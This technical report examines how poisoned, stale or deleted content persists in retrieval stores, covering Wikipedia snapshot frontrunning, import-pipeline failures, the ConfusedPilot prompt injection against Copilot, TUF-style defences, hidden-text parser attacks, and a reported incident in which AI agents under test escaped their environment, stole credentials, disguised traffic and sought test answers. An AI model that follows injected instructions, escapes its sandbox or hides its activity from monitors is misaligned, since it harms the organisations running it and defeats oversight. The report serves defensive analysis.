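Half of the reversals on English Wikipedia come within five minutes of the edit, and taking snapshots of pages in random order almost eliminates the risk from those edits, but it doesn't protect against an edit that survives for more than a day. An attacker can choose a neglected page where false text usually lasts, so the site-wide average is a poor guide to the risk on the pages most worth attacking.

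The 2.5-hour average is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. Carlini and colleagues report that 32% of reversals take more than an hour and that about 10% take more than a day. The average must then be at least

$$0.10 \times 24 + 0.22 \times 1 \approx 2.6 \text{ hours}$$

The average would be as low as this minimum only if every slow reversal came at the first possible moment. Rounding might explain a difference as small as 0.1 hours, but the true average is probably well above 2.5 hours. In that case, random order would protect somewhat less than 90% of articles.

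Carlini and colleagues add that the protection would be weaker if an attacker used several accounts to put the false text back after each reversal.

### Waiting before release

The second defence is to hold the snapshot before releasing it. Wikimedia would copy each page, wait a day, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators had made in the meantime. Extending the window from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits reversed in time from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the snapshot.

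A hold is the stronger defence because it works even against an attacker who knows the exact schedule. Restoring the false text during the wait would not help the attacker, since the publisher accepts late changes only from trusted moderators. This restriction also stops an attacker from using the wait to delete accurate text. However, the publisher must decide whom to trust, and the paper's academic reviewers wanted more discussion of how to tell trustworthy edits from untrustworthy ones.

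Delaying the copy by a day matters little for a monthly snapshot, but it would defeat the purpose of a connector that picks up changes every few minutes. An organisation with its own retrieval store can use a staged release to create a similar delay.

A much larger count suggests that a day may be too short. xcollazo measured how long each of 467 million edits lasted before someone reversed it, across all of Wikimedia's wikis, including its dictionaries and other projects.

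| Time allowed | Share of eventual reversals made by then |
|---|---|
| 48 hours | 55% |
| 7 days | 62% |
| 30 days | 70% |
| 90 days | 77% |
| 1 year | 87% |

These figures look much worse than the 90% within a day that Carlini and colleagues report, but the two counts measure different things. The larger one includes any edit that someone later undid by restoring a page to exactly an earlier version, and many of those edits were not vandalism. On some small dictionary sites, more than 95% of reversals came in a later calendar month than the edit, which looks more like maintenance by automated tools than like moderation. The 90% figure covers only English Wikipedia and probably understates delays, because Carlini and colleagues always assumed that the latest edit was at fault. For deliberate false edits that someone eventually reverses, the true figure probably lies between the two.

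Even so, the larger count suggests that a somewhat longer wait would still miss many cases. Extending a hold from 48 hours to 30 days would catch only another 15% of these reversals.

Neither defence helps if nobody notices the edit. Someone who changes a dose from 5 mg to 6 mg, with a plausible comment, may never be caught, whereas obvious vandalism such as replacing an article with insults is soon noticed. Carlini and colleagues also warn of gradual changes that look valid to a human reviewer but affect a model. An edit that stays on the site indefinitely doesn't need careful timing, since every later snapshot will contain it.

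### What Wikimedia has changed

Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the researchers published their paper. It has since rebuilt much of its export process, apparently more for reliability than to fix this weakness. The newer exports come from tables in a data lake, a large internal store that Wikimedia also uses for analysis. In January 2026, Wikimedia decided to publish these exports alongside the older XML dumps, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where its developers track their work. Wikimedia also marked the older dumps as deprecated, which means users should move to the replacement, and stopped publishing mid-month editions of either kind. The NSA's 2025 description of a twice-monthly snapshot is therefore out of date.

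Wikimedia's download page describes all the older XML dumps as deprecated, but an engineer explained in the January discussion that this covers only two sets of files: one with the current version of every page and one with the complete edit history. Wikimedia has no plan to remove the older file that contains articles, templates and a few other kinds of page. An import job that reads this file still relies on the older process, which now runs once a month. Fewer snapshots give an attacker fewer opportunities, but each captured edit stays in the latest snapshot for longer.

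How exposed the newer exports are depends on when they capture the text of each page. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* describes a daily updated table of every page's current version, which Wikimedia uses as a step in producing the exports. The export jobs start on the 1st of the month, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*. In one full run, writing out English Wikipedia's edit history took about 26 hours.

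Those 26 hours may not matter to an attacker. Data-lake tables of this kind normally let a job read one fixed version of the data. If the export works that way, every page has the same cut-off, and a page's position in the queue no longer affects which edit the export captures. That would remove the page-by-page order that the 2022 predictions depended on. But an attacker might still be able to predict the cut-off, perhaps more easily because there is only one.

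It isn't clear whether the job reads a fixed version, or in what order it processes pages. The output files are named by ranges of page numbers, but this shows only how the job divides its output. The page on the monthly jobs doesn't mention a hold for moderation either. An early design, in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, aimed to publish files with a delay of no more than two days. A one-day hold might fit within that limit, but the design doesn't include one. It is therefore unclear whether Wikimedia has adopted either of the proposed defences.

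The newer process creates another way for a snapshot to keep a reversed edit. Recent changes reach the tables as a stream of events, one for each change on a wiki. If the event for a false edit arrives but the event for its reversal goes missing, the table will contain the false text even if nobody timed the edit to the snapshot. Wikimedia compares the tables with the wikis to repair such gaps, once a day according to a February 2026 note on Wikimedia Phabricator. However, *MediaWiki content history dataset issues*, also on Phabricator, lists the accuracy of this check among the known problems with the data. It gives no count of lost reversals, so the size of this risk is unknown.

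### What the new checksum files can show

Each new export comes with a file of SHA-256 hashes. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*, the job creates this file only after the export of a wiki succeeds, so downloaders can also take its presence as a sign that the set is complete. The older dumps came with MD5 and SHA-1 hashes, which Wikimedia's *testwikidatawiki dump progress on 20240501* (2024) recommended for finding corrupted files. SHA-256 is an improvement because researchers have shown how to make two different files with the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash.

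But the new hashes don't protect against frontrunning, because the false text is already in the export when the job computes them. A matching hash means that the downloader has the same file as Wikimedia, and in this attack Wikimedia's own file contains the edit, so a poisoned snapshot passes the check.

The complete edit history is more useful here, because developers can use it to create their own hold. Suppose a developer wants Wikipedia as it stood on 1 September. The history published in October should include the reversals that editors made during September. For each page, the developer could take the version from 1 September or, if someone reversed it within the month, the version before the false edit. The data would then be a month old, and the developer would have to process far more text than the current articles contain. The developer would also have to decide which reversals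 to trust, for the same reason that Carlini and colleagues would accept them only from trusted moderators.

### Scoring edits before anyone reverses them

A prediction of whether editors will reverse an edit is available immediately, without the wait for moderators that a hold requires. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service, includes a "revert risk" score in its article data, which is a model's estimate of how likely editors are to reverse a particular version of a page. According to its *API Changelog*, Wikimedia Enterprise introduced the score in May 2024, replacing scores from an older system. In April 2026, it extended the score to Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of structured facts.

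An importer could use the score to delay only suspicious edits. If its threshold flagged the riskiest 5% of revisions, then on a day with 174,000 revisions to English Wikipedia it would hold back about 8,700 and accept the rest at once. No one would have to read the 8,700, because the store could keep the previous version of each page for a few days while editors reacted. The store would stay much more current than if the importer delayed every edit.

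It is uncertain how much protection the scores would give, since the changelog doesn't report how accurate they are. The model estimates whether editors will reverse an edit, not whether a statement is true. A crude insult should receive a high score, but a small change to a dose, written like an ordinary correction, could easily receive a low one. The scores therefore probably add the least protection where moderation is already weakest.

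The choice of feed affects both whether a false edit reaches a retrieval store and how long it stays there. Besides snapshots, Wikimedia Enterprise offers hourly files of changes and a continuous stream. A store that follows the stream will probably receive a false edit soon after it appears, without the attacker having to time it, but it should receive the reversal just as quickly. If the hospital group used the stream, a false dose that lasted half an hour on the wiki would last about half an hour in its store. With a monthly snapshot, the same edit would probably never arrive by chance, but if it did, it would stay for a month.

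## How incremental updates replace, skip and delete records

A nightly file of changes can bring a correction into a retrieval store within a day, provided the job that loads it finds the correction, writes it over the right record and removes whatever it replaces. The hospital group's job starts at 2:00. It reads the change cursor, fetches what has changed since that time, compares hashes to skip text it already holds, upserts the rest, applies deletion markers and moves the cursor forward. Any of these steps can fail without an attacker, and most of the evidence comes from software makers warning their customers about mistakes. The same mistakes help an attacker because they affect how long a false record lasts and whether a correction reaches it.

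### Fetching what has changed

A change cursor works only if a record's timestamp moves forward every time the record changes. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a program called an indexer copies files into a search index. Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage* describes two cases in which a file's timestamp does not move forward. If someone renames a folder, the files inside can keep their old timestamps, so the indexer does not fetch them again even though their addresses have changed. If someone deletes a file and later restores it, the file also keeps its old timestamp, so an indexer that has already processed newer files will skip it.

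Because of the second exception, restoring a deleted file may not return it to the store. Suppose the hospital keeps its blood thinner guideline as a file in Azure, and someone with a stolen password deletes it. The nightly job then removes the guideline from the store. An administrator restores the file the next morning, and staff can open it again, but it is still missing from the store. A doctor who asks about the drug gets only other documents that mention it. Microsoft's remedy is to resave the file's metadata, which gives the file a new timestamp.

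Some sources let people set the timestamp themselves, for example by filling in a "last updated" field. If a change is dated earlier than the cursor, the incremental job never fetches it. Backdating can therefore keep a correction out of the store, though it can't bring false text in through an incremental update. It can also delay an alteration until the next full import, where the alteration would be harder to spot.

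### Comparing hashes

Computing embeddings takes time, so many jobs hash each passage and skip any they have loaded before. LangChain, an open-source library for building software around language models, has a function for this. According to its reference page, *index*, the function identifies each document by its hash, and a "record manager" keeps track of which documents are in the store. *Record Managers* describes the same method in Flowise, a tool that builds on LangChain. Flowise neither embeds nor upserts a passage whose hash already exists.

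Skipping is safe only if different texts always have different hashes. LangChain uses SHA-1 by default, and warns in its documentation that a motivated attacker could craft two texts with the same hash. The job would treat the second text as a copy of the first and skip it. This is a fairly small risk because the attacker has to write both texts. Nobody has shown how to match the SHA-1 hash of a page that someone else wrote, so the hospital's own guidelines are not exposed to this attack. LangChain also offers SHA-256, SHA-512 and BLAKE2b, and recommends that new applications use a stronger option than the default. An existing application that switches hashes also has to change its index, or it will end up with duplicates.

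### Upserting under the right identifier

An upsert replaces the correct record only if the identifier refers to the same record in the source and the store. LangChain's function doesn't let users choose identifiers and derives them from a hash of each passage. If someone corrects a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg, the passage gets a new hash and therefore a new identifier, so the function adds the corrected passage without replacing the wrong one. The wrong passage stays in the store unless the clean-up step deletes it.

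LlamaIndex, another open-source library for RAG, had the opposite problem. *CVE-2025-6211 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), concerns the LlamaIndex component that reads documents from a service called Docugami. The component used MD5 hashes to generate identifiers for passages. When the same words appeared in two parts of a document, both passages got the same identifier and one overwrote the other. For example, a guideline might repeat "Halve the dose in patients with kidney disease" under two drugs. If one copy overwrote the other, only one drug would keep the instruction.

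The title of MITRE's official record of the flaw, *MD5 Hash Collision in run-llama/llama_index* (2025), is misleading. Identical text has the same hash under any algorithm, so replacing MD5 with SHA-256 would not have helped. The record rates the flaw's severity at 6.5 out of 10 and classes it as an "expected behavior violation". NVD has not added its own score. The record notes a proof of concept but no attacks, so the flaw is better evidence that identifiers can easily clash than that anyone has exploited such a clash.

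The vulnerability records also disagree about which versions are affected. NVD lists the flaw as present up to version 0.12.28 and fixed in version 0.3.1, which looks like an earlier release. GitLab's *CVE-2025-6211* (2025) lists the flaw under a separate package for the Docugami reader, which probably has its own numbering, and lists the main library as affected before version 0.12.41. MITRE's record lists the main library as affected only before version 0.3.1, so a scanner that relied on this field would pass version 0.12.28 as safe.

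Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for building applications on language models, needed a similar repair. Arceo explains in *Updating chunk id generation to ensure uniqueness* that its identifiers combined a document's identifier with the passage's text, which was not always unique, so he added the passage's position. That prevents the overwriting, but a paragraph inserted near the top of a page now shifts everything below it, so every later passage gets a new identifier and the job has to delete the old ones.

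An identifier clash between sources would be more dangerous than one within a document. Suppose the hospital's wiki and its guideline library both number their pages from 1, and the store uses the page number alone as the identifier. When someone edits wiki page 412, the next run replaces guideline 412. Anyone who can edit the wiki could overwrite a guideline without access to the guideline library. Putting the source's name in front of every identifier prevents this, provided the importer adds the name itself.

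An upsert also works correctly only if the incoming record is newer than the stored one. This is why the National Library of Medicine tells PubMed users to load its daily files in numerical order. If a job crashes and someone reruns an old file without the later ones, every record in that file goes back to its earlier text, including any error that the library has since corrected. The run still reports success because each write worked. A version number on each record would let the job reject older records.

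### Deleting what the source no longer has

LangChain's function offers four clean-up settings.

| Setting | What the function deletes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| None (the default) | Nothing | Old versions and deleted pages stay in the store |
| Incremental | Outdated passages from any page that appears in the run, as the run proceeds | A page deleted at the source does not appear, so its passages stay |
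| Scoped full | The same passages, but after the run | As for incremental |
| Full | Everything that the run did not return | An incomplete run deletes good records |

An old version left in the store is a problem because similarity search doesn't rank newer versions higher. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from 30 days to 60, where both versions match a question about the policy almost equally well. *StaleBench* (2026) tested real facts with old and new versions in the same store, and the search returned the old one 53% of the time. If the hospital used LangChain's default setting, correcting a dose on the wiki could leave doctors with a roughly even chance of getting the old dose.

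*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites VersionRAG, which tracks document versions and answered 90% of questions correctly on a test about changing documents, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG. Systems that track versions still depend on the import to record which version replaced which.

The full setting handles deletions by treating anything missing from the run as deleted. *Indexing modes*, a guide from the enterprise search company Glean, warns of a source that returns only 12 of its 10,000 pages because of a temporary error. If the connector treats this as a complete run, Glean deletes the other 9,988. The guide tells developers to make the run fail instead, since a failed run is recoverable. An attacker who could interrupt a source partway through a run could therefore cause deletions without having permission to delete anything.

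A job could catch the worst cases by counting the missing records before it deletes them and stopping if the number is far above normal. After each run, LangChain's function returns the number of documents it added, updated, deleted and skipped. These counts would not reveal a single altered dose, which adds one to a total of 20,000.

In Azure, detecting changes to stored files is automatic but detecting deletions is not. Microsoft recommends a "soft delete", in which the source marks a file as deleted and keeps it until the indexer has removed its copy. This mark serves as the deletion marker, and it works only under several conditions:

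- The policy has to be in place before the first run. Documents deleted earlier stay in the index even if an administrator adds the policy later and resets the indexer.
- In the version that relies on Azure's built-in soft delete, the source has to keep the marked file until the indexer reaches it. If the file disappears first, the copy stays.
- The built-in version also requires administrators to turn off blob versioning, which keeps earlier versions of each file and would help them to undo an alteration.
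- Neither version works when one file produces several index entries. Someone then has to request each deletion separately.

The last condition is the most serious for RAG, because cutting a file into passages often produces exactly this arrangement.

A full clean-up can also miss records that were added to the store in some other way. LangChain's *How to reindex data to keep your vectorstore in-sync* warns against using the indexing function with a store that already contains other content, because the record manager has no entry for that content. If an intruder writes a passage directly into the store, even a nightly full clean-up would probably leave it there. Rebuilding the store from its sources would remove it.

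Even a successful deletion may leave traces. Many vector stores speed up searches with a graph that links each vector to its neighbours. According to *Ghost Echoes* (2026), deleting a record removes its identifier but does not rebuild the graph, so the links formed around that record can still influence which passages a search finds. These links are a much smaller problem than a passage that survives whole, because they cannot return the false text. Text derived from a record is more worrying. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with long-term memory, notes that a document's influence can persist in saved prompts and summaries after the document is removed from the index. *Lightfoot* (2026) compares retrieval systems that first turn documents into a graph of facts. Five of them let users delete a document, but none has documentation or tests that address whether the resulting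 graph matches one that never contained it.

### Advancing the cursor

When the run ends, the job stores a new cursor for the following night. Glean advises developers to store the run's start time, and only if the run succeeded. Suppose the hospital's job queries the wiki at 2:00 and finishes at 2:40. If it stores 2:40, the next run will miss a correction made at 2:15. With 20,000 changes spread evenly over the day, a 40-minute gap would contain about 550 of them. Each missed change stays missing until someone edits the page again or the hospital runs a full import. Storing a new cursor after a failed run is worse, because the next run can skip every change the failed run should have imported.

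Starting slightly too early is usually harmless, because reloading an unchanged document makes no difference to readers. Glean suggests overlapping runs a little where a source records changes only to the nearest minute.

The cursor can also move too far if a job sets it to the latest timestamp found in the data. If one record is dated next year, the job will skip every genuine change until then as old. Rejecting future timestamps prevents this, as does setting the cursor from the importer's own clock.

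### One account for every source

A connector usually writes to the store under a single service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. A dosing guideline that a committee approved and a wiki note that a trainee typed last night may therefore enter the hospital's store through the same account and in the same format. Each item carries a list of who may read it, but that list does not establish who wrote the text or whether anyone approved it. The embedding does not establish this either, and *Always-On Agents* notes that it carries no information about what a passage has replaced. A search based only on similarity ranks the trainee's note above the guideline if the note's wording is closer to the doctor's question.

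Permissions can also change during import. In Microsoft's connectors, an administrator can make an item visible to the whole organisation, whatever its permissions at the source. Microsoft also warns that the number of indexed items can drop to zero if the sign-in of the account authorising a connection expires before the next full import renews it.

Attackers who write through the normal route exploit this equal standing. In *PIDP-Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) name automated ingestion as one way for false passages to enter a store, and state that their attack works best where nobody strongly authenticates updates or checks their origin. The hospital could reduce the risk by giving each connector its own account, with permission to write only to that source's records. It could also label each passage with its source and approval status, so that the retriever can rank committee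 guidelines above notes. Separate accounts limit what an attacker can overwrite with a stolen credential, while the ranking helps against a false wiki page that arrives through the wiki's own connector, which separate accounts would not stop.

### ConfusedPilot

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of the problem in a commercial assistant, Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answers employees' questions from their company's files. The paper's title refers to the "confused deputy", a program with broad permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. In the researchers' scenario, a junior saleswoman shares a false sales report, and a director asks Copilot about sales.

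The false report alone did not work, because Copilot described and linked to both reports, so the director would have noticed the contradiction. The attack succeeded when the false report also contained an instruction claiming priority over other documents. Copilot then left out the genuine report, even though the saleswoman could not edit or delete it. Other instructions made Copilot omit its sources or refuse to answer questions on the subject. These results depend on both the import and the model obeying text inside a document.

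The researchers also deleted documents and repeated the same question until the answer changed. Copilot kept using a deleted false document for about 42 seconds and a deleted genuine one for about 164 seconds. When they removed the text but kept the document, the delays were longer, about 74 and 183 seconds. The researchers attribute the delays to periodic indexing, which can leave the searchable copy out of date. During this time Copilot could still cite the deleted document, but the link did not work, so a reader could not check who had written it.

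A false answer can outlast the document it came from, even if that document exists for only three minutes. If the director pastes the answer into a new report, Copilot can index that report and draw on it later. A deletion marker for the original document does not affect the new report, which has its own identifier and an honest author.

The measurements come from one product in 2024, and it is unclear whether the delays are the same today. Microsoft states in its current documentation that Copilot indexes changes to existing documents immediately and new shared SharePoint files daily, but it gives no time for deletions. Permission changes have been slower. In April 2025, a member of Microsoft's external staff, replying to Zeeshan in *Copilot Agent Still Providing Responses After SharePoint Permissions Changed*, wrote that they can take 24 to 48 hours. For connectors, Microsoft's *Support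 permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025) lists as launched a feature that updates permissions during incremental runs. Previously, these updates had to wait for a full run, usually daily.

Content from connectors can remain after its source is deleted for much longer than the seconds RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured, because the deletion may not be processed until the next full run. For one preview feature that displays connector content, Microsoft aims to process deletions within 30 days. Microsoft also says it cannot directly see when an item disappears from the source of a connector built by a partner or customer. For a hospital with many connectors, these gaps matter more than Copilot's short delay.

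Security specialists disagreed about the remedy. David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro told The Stack, a technology news site, that a store is safer if internal users cannot freely add to it. That restriction would protect the hospital's guidelines but exclude the wiki, which is useful because staff can edit it. Philip Rathle of Neo4j, which sells graph databases, recommended adding a graph of curated facts. Curation might keep some false documents out, but *Lightfoot*'s findings on deletion suggest that removing one later could be harder.

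The false report in ConfusedPilot could affect any question about those sales, so the attacker did not have to predict the director's wording. Xu and colleagues class 31 of the 64 attack papers in their survey as having broad targets of this kind, such as unknown future questions on a topic. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers deal with such targets.

### The Update Framework

Software update systems face several of the same problems, since they also have to determine whether a file is current, complete and from an authorized source. The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for securing such updates. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software.

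TUF protects against attackers who control the connection or a download server, and it limits the damage from a stolen key. It divides the work of signing among four roles:

- The targets role signs a list of files with their hashes and sizes. It can let other roles sign for some of the files.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current version number of every such list.
- The timestamp role signs a short, dated statement containing the hash of the snapshot file. An automated process renews it regularly.
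- The root role names the keys that the other roles may use. Its own keys should stay offline, on equipment with no network connection.

A client, the program that fetches updates, begins with the timestamp file and works back to the file it wants. It accepts signed metadata only if the version number is no lower than the one it already has and the expiry date has not passed:

$$v_{\text{new}} \ge v_{\text{stored}} \quad\text{and}\quad t_{\text{now}} < t_{\text{expiry}}$$

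The attacks that TUF's *Security* defines have close parallels in data updates.

| Attack | Parallel in the hospital's store | TUF's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback: supplying files older than those the client has seen | Last year's doses replace this year's | Refuse lower version numbers |
| Freeze: supplying the same old files indefinitely | Every run finds "no changes" while the source moves on | Let signed metadata expire |
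| Mix-and-match: combining files that never existed together | A new guideline appears with an old dose table | Sign a list of which versions belong together |

TUF also covers fast-forward attacks, in which an attacker raises version numbers so high that genuine updates look old. Similarly, if a nightly job's cursor is set to a date next year, the job treats new records as old and skips them.

### What carries over to data

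Version numbers also work well for data, even though data often returns to earlier wording. When a Wikipedia editor reverses a false edit, the new version has the same text as an old one. A pipeline that rejects old version numbers would still accept the correction because its number is higher, whereas one that rejects old text would block it. The source has to assign these numbers, and timestamps are a poor substitute, as Azure's restored files show.

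Expiry dates may be even more useful for data than for software. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from a project that signs open-source software, calls TUF's regular freshness signatures its most controversial part by far, because the threat they address is fairly narrow. But copies of data often stop updating without an attack. Microsoft notes that when an administrator pauses a connector, its content remains searchable, but nothing new arrives until someone resumes it. If a guideline library signed a new statement with an expiry date every night, even when nothing had changed, the hospital could tell whether the library had no updates or the updates had stopped arriving. The hospital would still have to decide what to do when a statement expired, since withdrawing every guideline could be more dangerous than showing them with a warning.

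TUF's signed lists could also solve much of the deletion problem. If a source published a complete list of its current identifiers, the importer could find deleted records by comparing that list with its own copy, without relying on a marker for each deletion. TUF doesn't require clients to remove files they have already installed, so the importer would need its own rule for removing records that are no longer listed. SHA-256 hashes for all 10 million records would take a manageable 320 MB, and with a separate list for each source, the hospital would download only the lists that had changed.

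Protection against mix-and-match attacks works only within one publisher's data. A pharmacy department can sign a statement that guideline version 8 belongs with dose table version 5. Nobody can sign such a statement for the whole store, because the wiki, the guideline library and PubMed change independently and routinely produce combinations of records that never existed before.

The Update Framework (TUF) is hardest to apply where a person would have to approve each change. It forbids automated online keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install. This suits software that a team releases every few weeks, but nobody can read and sign 20,000 changes a night. An automated process could sign them all, but it would also sign a change that introduces a false drug dose, because TUF does not examine the contents of files. Most websites and wikis don't sign their pages.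 If the importer signs the pages on arrival, the signature protects them only against later tampering.

Limited delegation is a compromise. The hospital could require a pharmacist's offline key for the dosing guidelines and use an automated key to sign everything else. If 20 of the night's changes affected doses, a pharmacist spending 30 seconds on each could check them in ten minutes. The other 19,980 would go through unread, as they do now, but none of them could replace a dosing guideline.

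## When reading a file runs its code or extracts hidden text

A pharmacist who approves a dosing guideline reads it on a screen, but the import job opens the same file with a parser. A crafted file can exploit a flaw in the parser and make the importing machine disclose data or run code. Even a parser that works as intended can extract text that the pharmacist never saw. Isolating the parser protects the machine but doesn't keep out hidden text, which an importer can catch only by comparing the extracted text with the displayed page.

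### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, which hosts the PubMed copy described earlier, uses programs called workers to process the datasets its users upload. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), attackers used a malicious dataset in July 2026 to run code on one of these workers, then gained control of the machine it ran on. OpenAI later identified the attackers as AI agents it was testing. The agents collected credentials for cloud services and for clusters, the groups of machines that run the company's software. Over a weekend, they moved into several internal clusters.

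The disclosure describes two ways of running code on the worker. One is a loader that executes code supplied with a dataset, and the other is template injection, in which software treats part of a configuration file as commands. Eleven days later, Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), one of the two flaws disclosed files, including the worker's secrets and source code, and the other was the template injection. The difference matters for defence because a rule against running code from datasets would not have stopped the worker from disclosing its secrets.

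Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and the company credits the links between several alerts with revealing the intrusion. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the fuller account by the technology company noze, several security tools raised alerts, but nothing gave them enough priority or combined them during the attack. Both accounts can be true if the alerts were linked late. The recorded activity began on 9 July and ended on 13 July, after the security team cut the agents' network access. The busiest day was a Saturday, with 7,677 actions.

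Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions across the whole campaign. Many of these did not involve Hugging Face, because the count includes the agents' escape from OpenAI's test environment and their takeover of a machine at another company. The investigators got much of this detail by luck, from logs that the agents had left on that machine. The agents had also disguised their traffic, and noze reports that a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as investigators found after decoding the traffic.

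Hugging Face then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. It blocked workers from reaching the cloud service that issues machine credentials. According to noze, it had not blocked that access before the attack.

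### Access and alteration

The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets, though the agents' access could have allowed it. One stolen credential for a shared connector gave them administrator rights over several clusters. The table, based on noze's summary, separates what the agents could reach from what investigators concluded about changes.

| What the agents reached | What investigators found |
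|---|---|
| The company's source code, with permission to change it | No unauthorised changes to the code, and published packages that match their expected hashes |
| An internal database behind the dataset service | The agents read it but never wrote to it |
| Five datasets of solutions to security tests | The agents accessed them |
| Public models and datasets belonging to other users | No sign that the intrusion affected them |

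The agents opened a pull request, which proposes a change to the code but does not alter the software unless someone accepts it. No unauthorised package shipped, but Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this does not mean nobody had write access.

The evidence is strongest for the packages, because a matching hash shows that a file has not changed, provided the agents could not also change the stored hash. A log search is weaker evidence because it can find only what the logs recorded. As noze points out, all of these findings come from the company that was attacked. Even so, the public datasets are probably intact. Hugging Face believes that the agents wanted to steal the answers to a security test, and altering other people's datasets would not have helped them do that. An attacker who wanted to poison data would have had a reason to use the same access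 to alter datasets.

A hospital would face the same danger if its parser ran with the password to the retrieval store. An attacker who wrote one malicious PDF could then change any of the 10 million records, including those from sources the attacker has no permission to edit.

### Isolating the parser

People who run an importer can assume that some file will eventually take over the parser, and limit what the attacker would gain. Chizhik (2026) argues in *Hugging Face Hacked* that anyone who processes outside data is running a system that executes code, and should protect it as carefully as the machines used to build and test software. That standard may be low. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that software build steps and dataset pipelines get the same security scrutiny, "which is almost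 none".

In the hospital's case, an isolated worker with no passwords or network connection would receive one file and return plain text. A separate program, which never opens the original file, would write that text to the store. If a malicious file took over the worker, the file's author could falsify the text returned for that file, which they could have done anyway by writing something false in it, but they could not reach the other records.

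This works only if the hospital discards the worker after each file, because a worker compromised by one file could falsify every file it handles afterwards. If a fresh worker took a second to start, 20,000 changes would add about 5.6 hours each night. Running 16 workers in parallel would reduce that to about 20 minutes.

Some workers need credentials, such as those that fetch files from a source. For these, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials with as few permissions as possible. Blocking outside addresses is a poor substitute for removing secrets. The agents at Hugging Face sent results back through the company's own API and through datasets they controlled there, and blocking other websites might have left both routes open.

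Isolation makes some files harder to import. A document that links to images or tables elsewhere will arrive incomplete unless a separate program fetches them first. Similarly, if operators refuse to run loaders supplied with datasets, data that depends on such a loader is unusable until someone converts it to a plain format. Converting it requires running the loader at least once, so that should also happen on an isolated machine. Chizhik describes both entry points at Hugging Face as convenience features, which suggests why operators may be reluctant to give them up.

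Monitoring can supplement isolation. Elastic, which sells security software, says its existing rules watch for the kinds of behaviour seen in the intrusion. But Hugging Face also had tools that raised alerts, and the agents still operated for days. A worker that holds no secrets is safer even if nobody reads the alerts in time.

### Text that the reviewer does not see

An isolated parser still returns whatever text it finds in the file, which attackers can exploit. In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) sort attacks that poison a RAG system's knowledge into nine types. They also introduce two ways to attack through the document loader, the component that parses files for the system. Content injection adds text that a reader does not see, and content obfuscation disguises content so that the loader misreads it.

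Castagnaro and colleagues built a toolkit that applies 19 techniques to Word, HTML and PDF files, then tested it on five popular loaders. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. This figure measures only whether an attack worked on the loader. To change an answer, the search would still have to retrieve the planted text, and the model would have to use it. The researchers therefore also tested six complete RAG systems, some of them pipelines whose workings they could inspect and others closed services, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants. They report high success rates on these as well.

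*CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes research on text hidden in web page comments, which browsers do not display but which remain in the raw text that a model may receive. In other work, altered fonts made the letters on the page differ from the characters in the file. Researchers have also used hidden instructions in academic papers to change the scores those papers received from language models acting as reviewers.

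Hidden text can mislead a model even if it contains no instructions. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested Office files that contain only misleading content, which filters for malicious instructions would not detect. Li first placed unique markers throughout sample files and ran the files through ten widely used parsers. At least one parser extracted text hidden in the normal view from 19 kinds of location, and at least one dropped visible text from another 12. For example, several Word parsers skip footers, so a maximum dose given in a guideline's footer may never reach the retrieval store.

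Parsers can also return a different number from the one on screen. Suppose a pharmacist's spreadsheet stores doses in micrograms but displays them in milligrams, so a stored 5,000 appears as 5. Six of the seven spreadsheet parsers that Li tested returned the stored number. If the column heading says "mg", the model would receive a dose a thousand times too high, even without an attack.

Li then built five misleading files and gave them to four chat assistants and four coding agents, as deployed in October 2026. An attack counted as successful if the answer was based on the false reading and did not mention a discrepancy.

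| How the file misleads the model | Success rate across the eight products |
|---|---|
| A number's stored value differs from the one on display | 88% |
| Hidden text makes a false claim | 65% |
| A hidden prefix reverses the meaning of a visible word | 61% |
| A safety limit appears only in a part of the page that the parser skips | 58% |
| The parser reads text boxes in the wrong order, which reverses a sentence | 50% |

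Every product failed on at least one file. Each rate comes from ten attempts per product, but Li used few different files, so the rates are a better measure of how consistently these files work than of how often a new file would.

How a product reads a file seems to matter more than which model it uses. Anthropic's chat assistant, Claude, gave the false reading in 80% of trials, while its coding agent, Claude Code, did so in 24%. Claude Code usually unpacked the file and inspected its parts, while the two coding agents that failed most often relied on standard text extraction. In a separate experiment, Li gave three models the same questions and changed only the extracted text. All three gave the false reading every time with the misleading text and never with text from a clean file. One model checked an inflated total against the individual items, but the parser had inflated the items by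 the same factor, so the sum matched.

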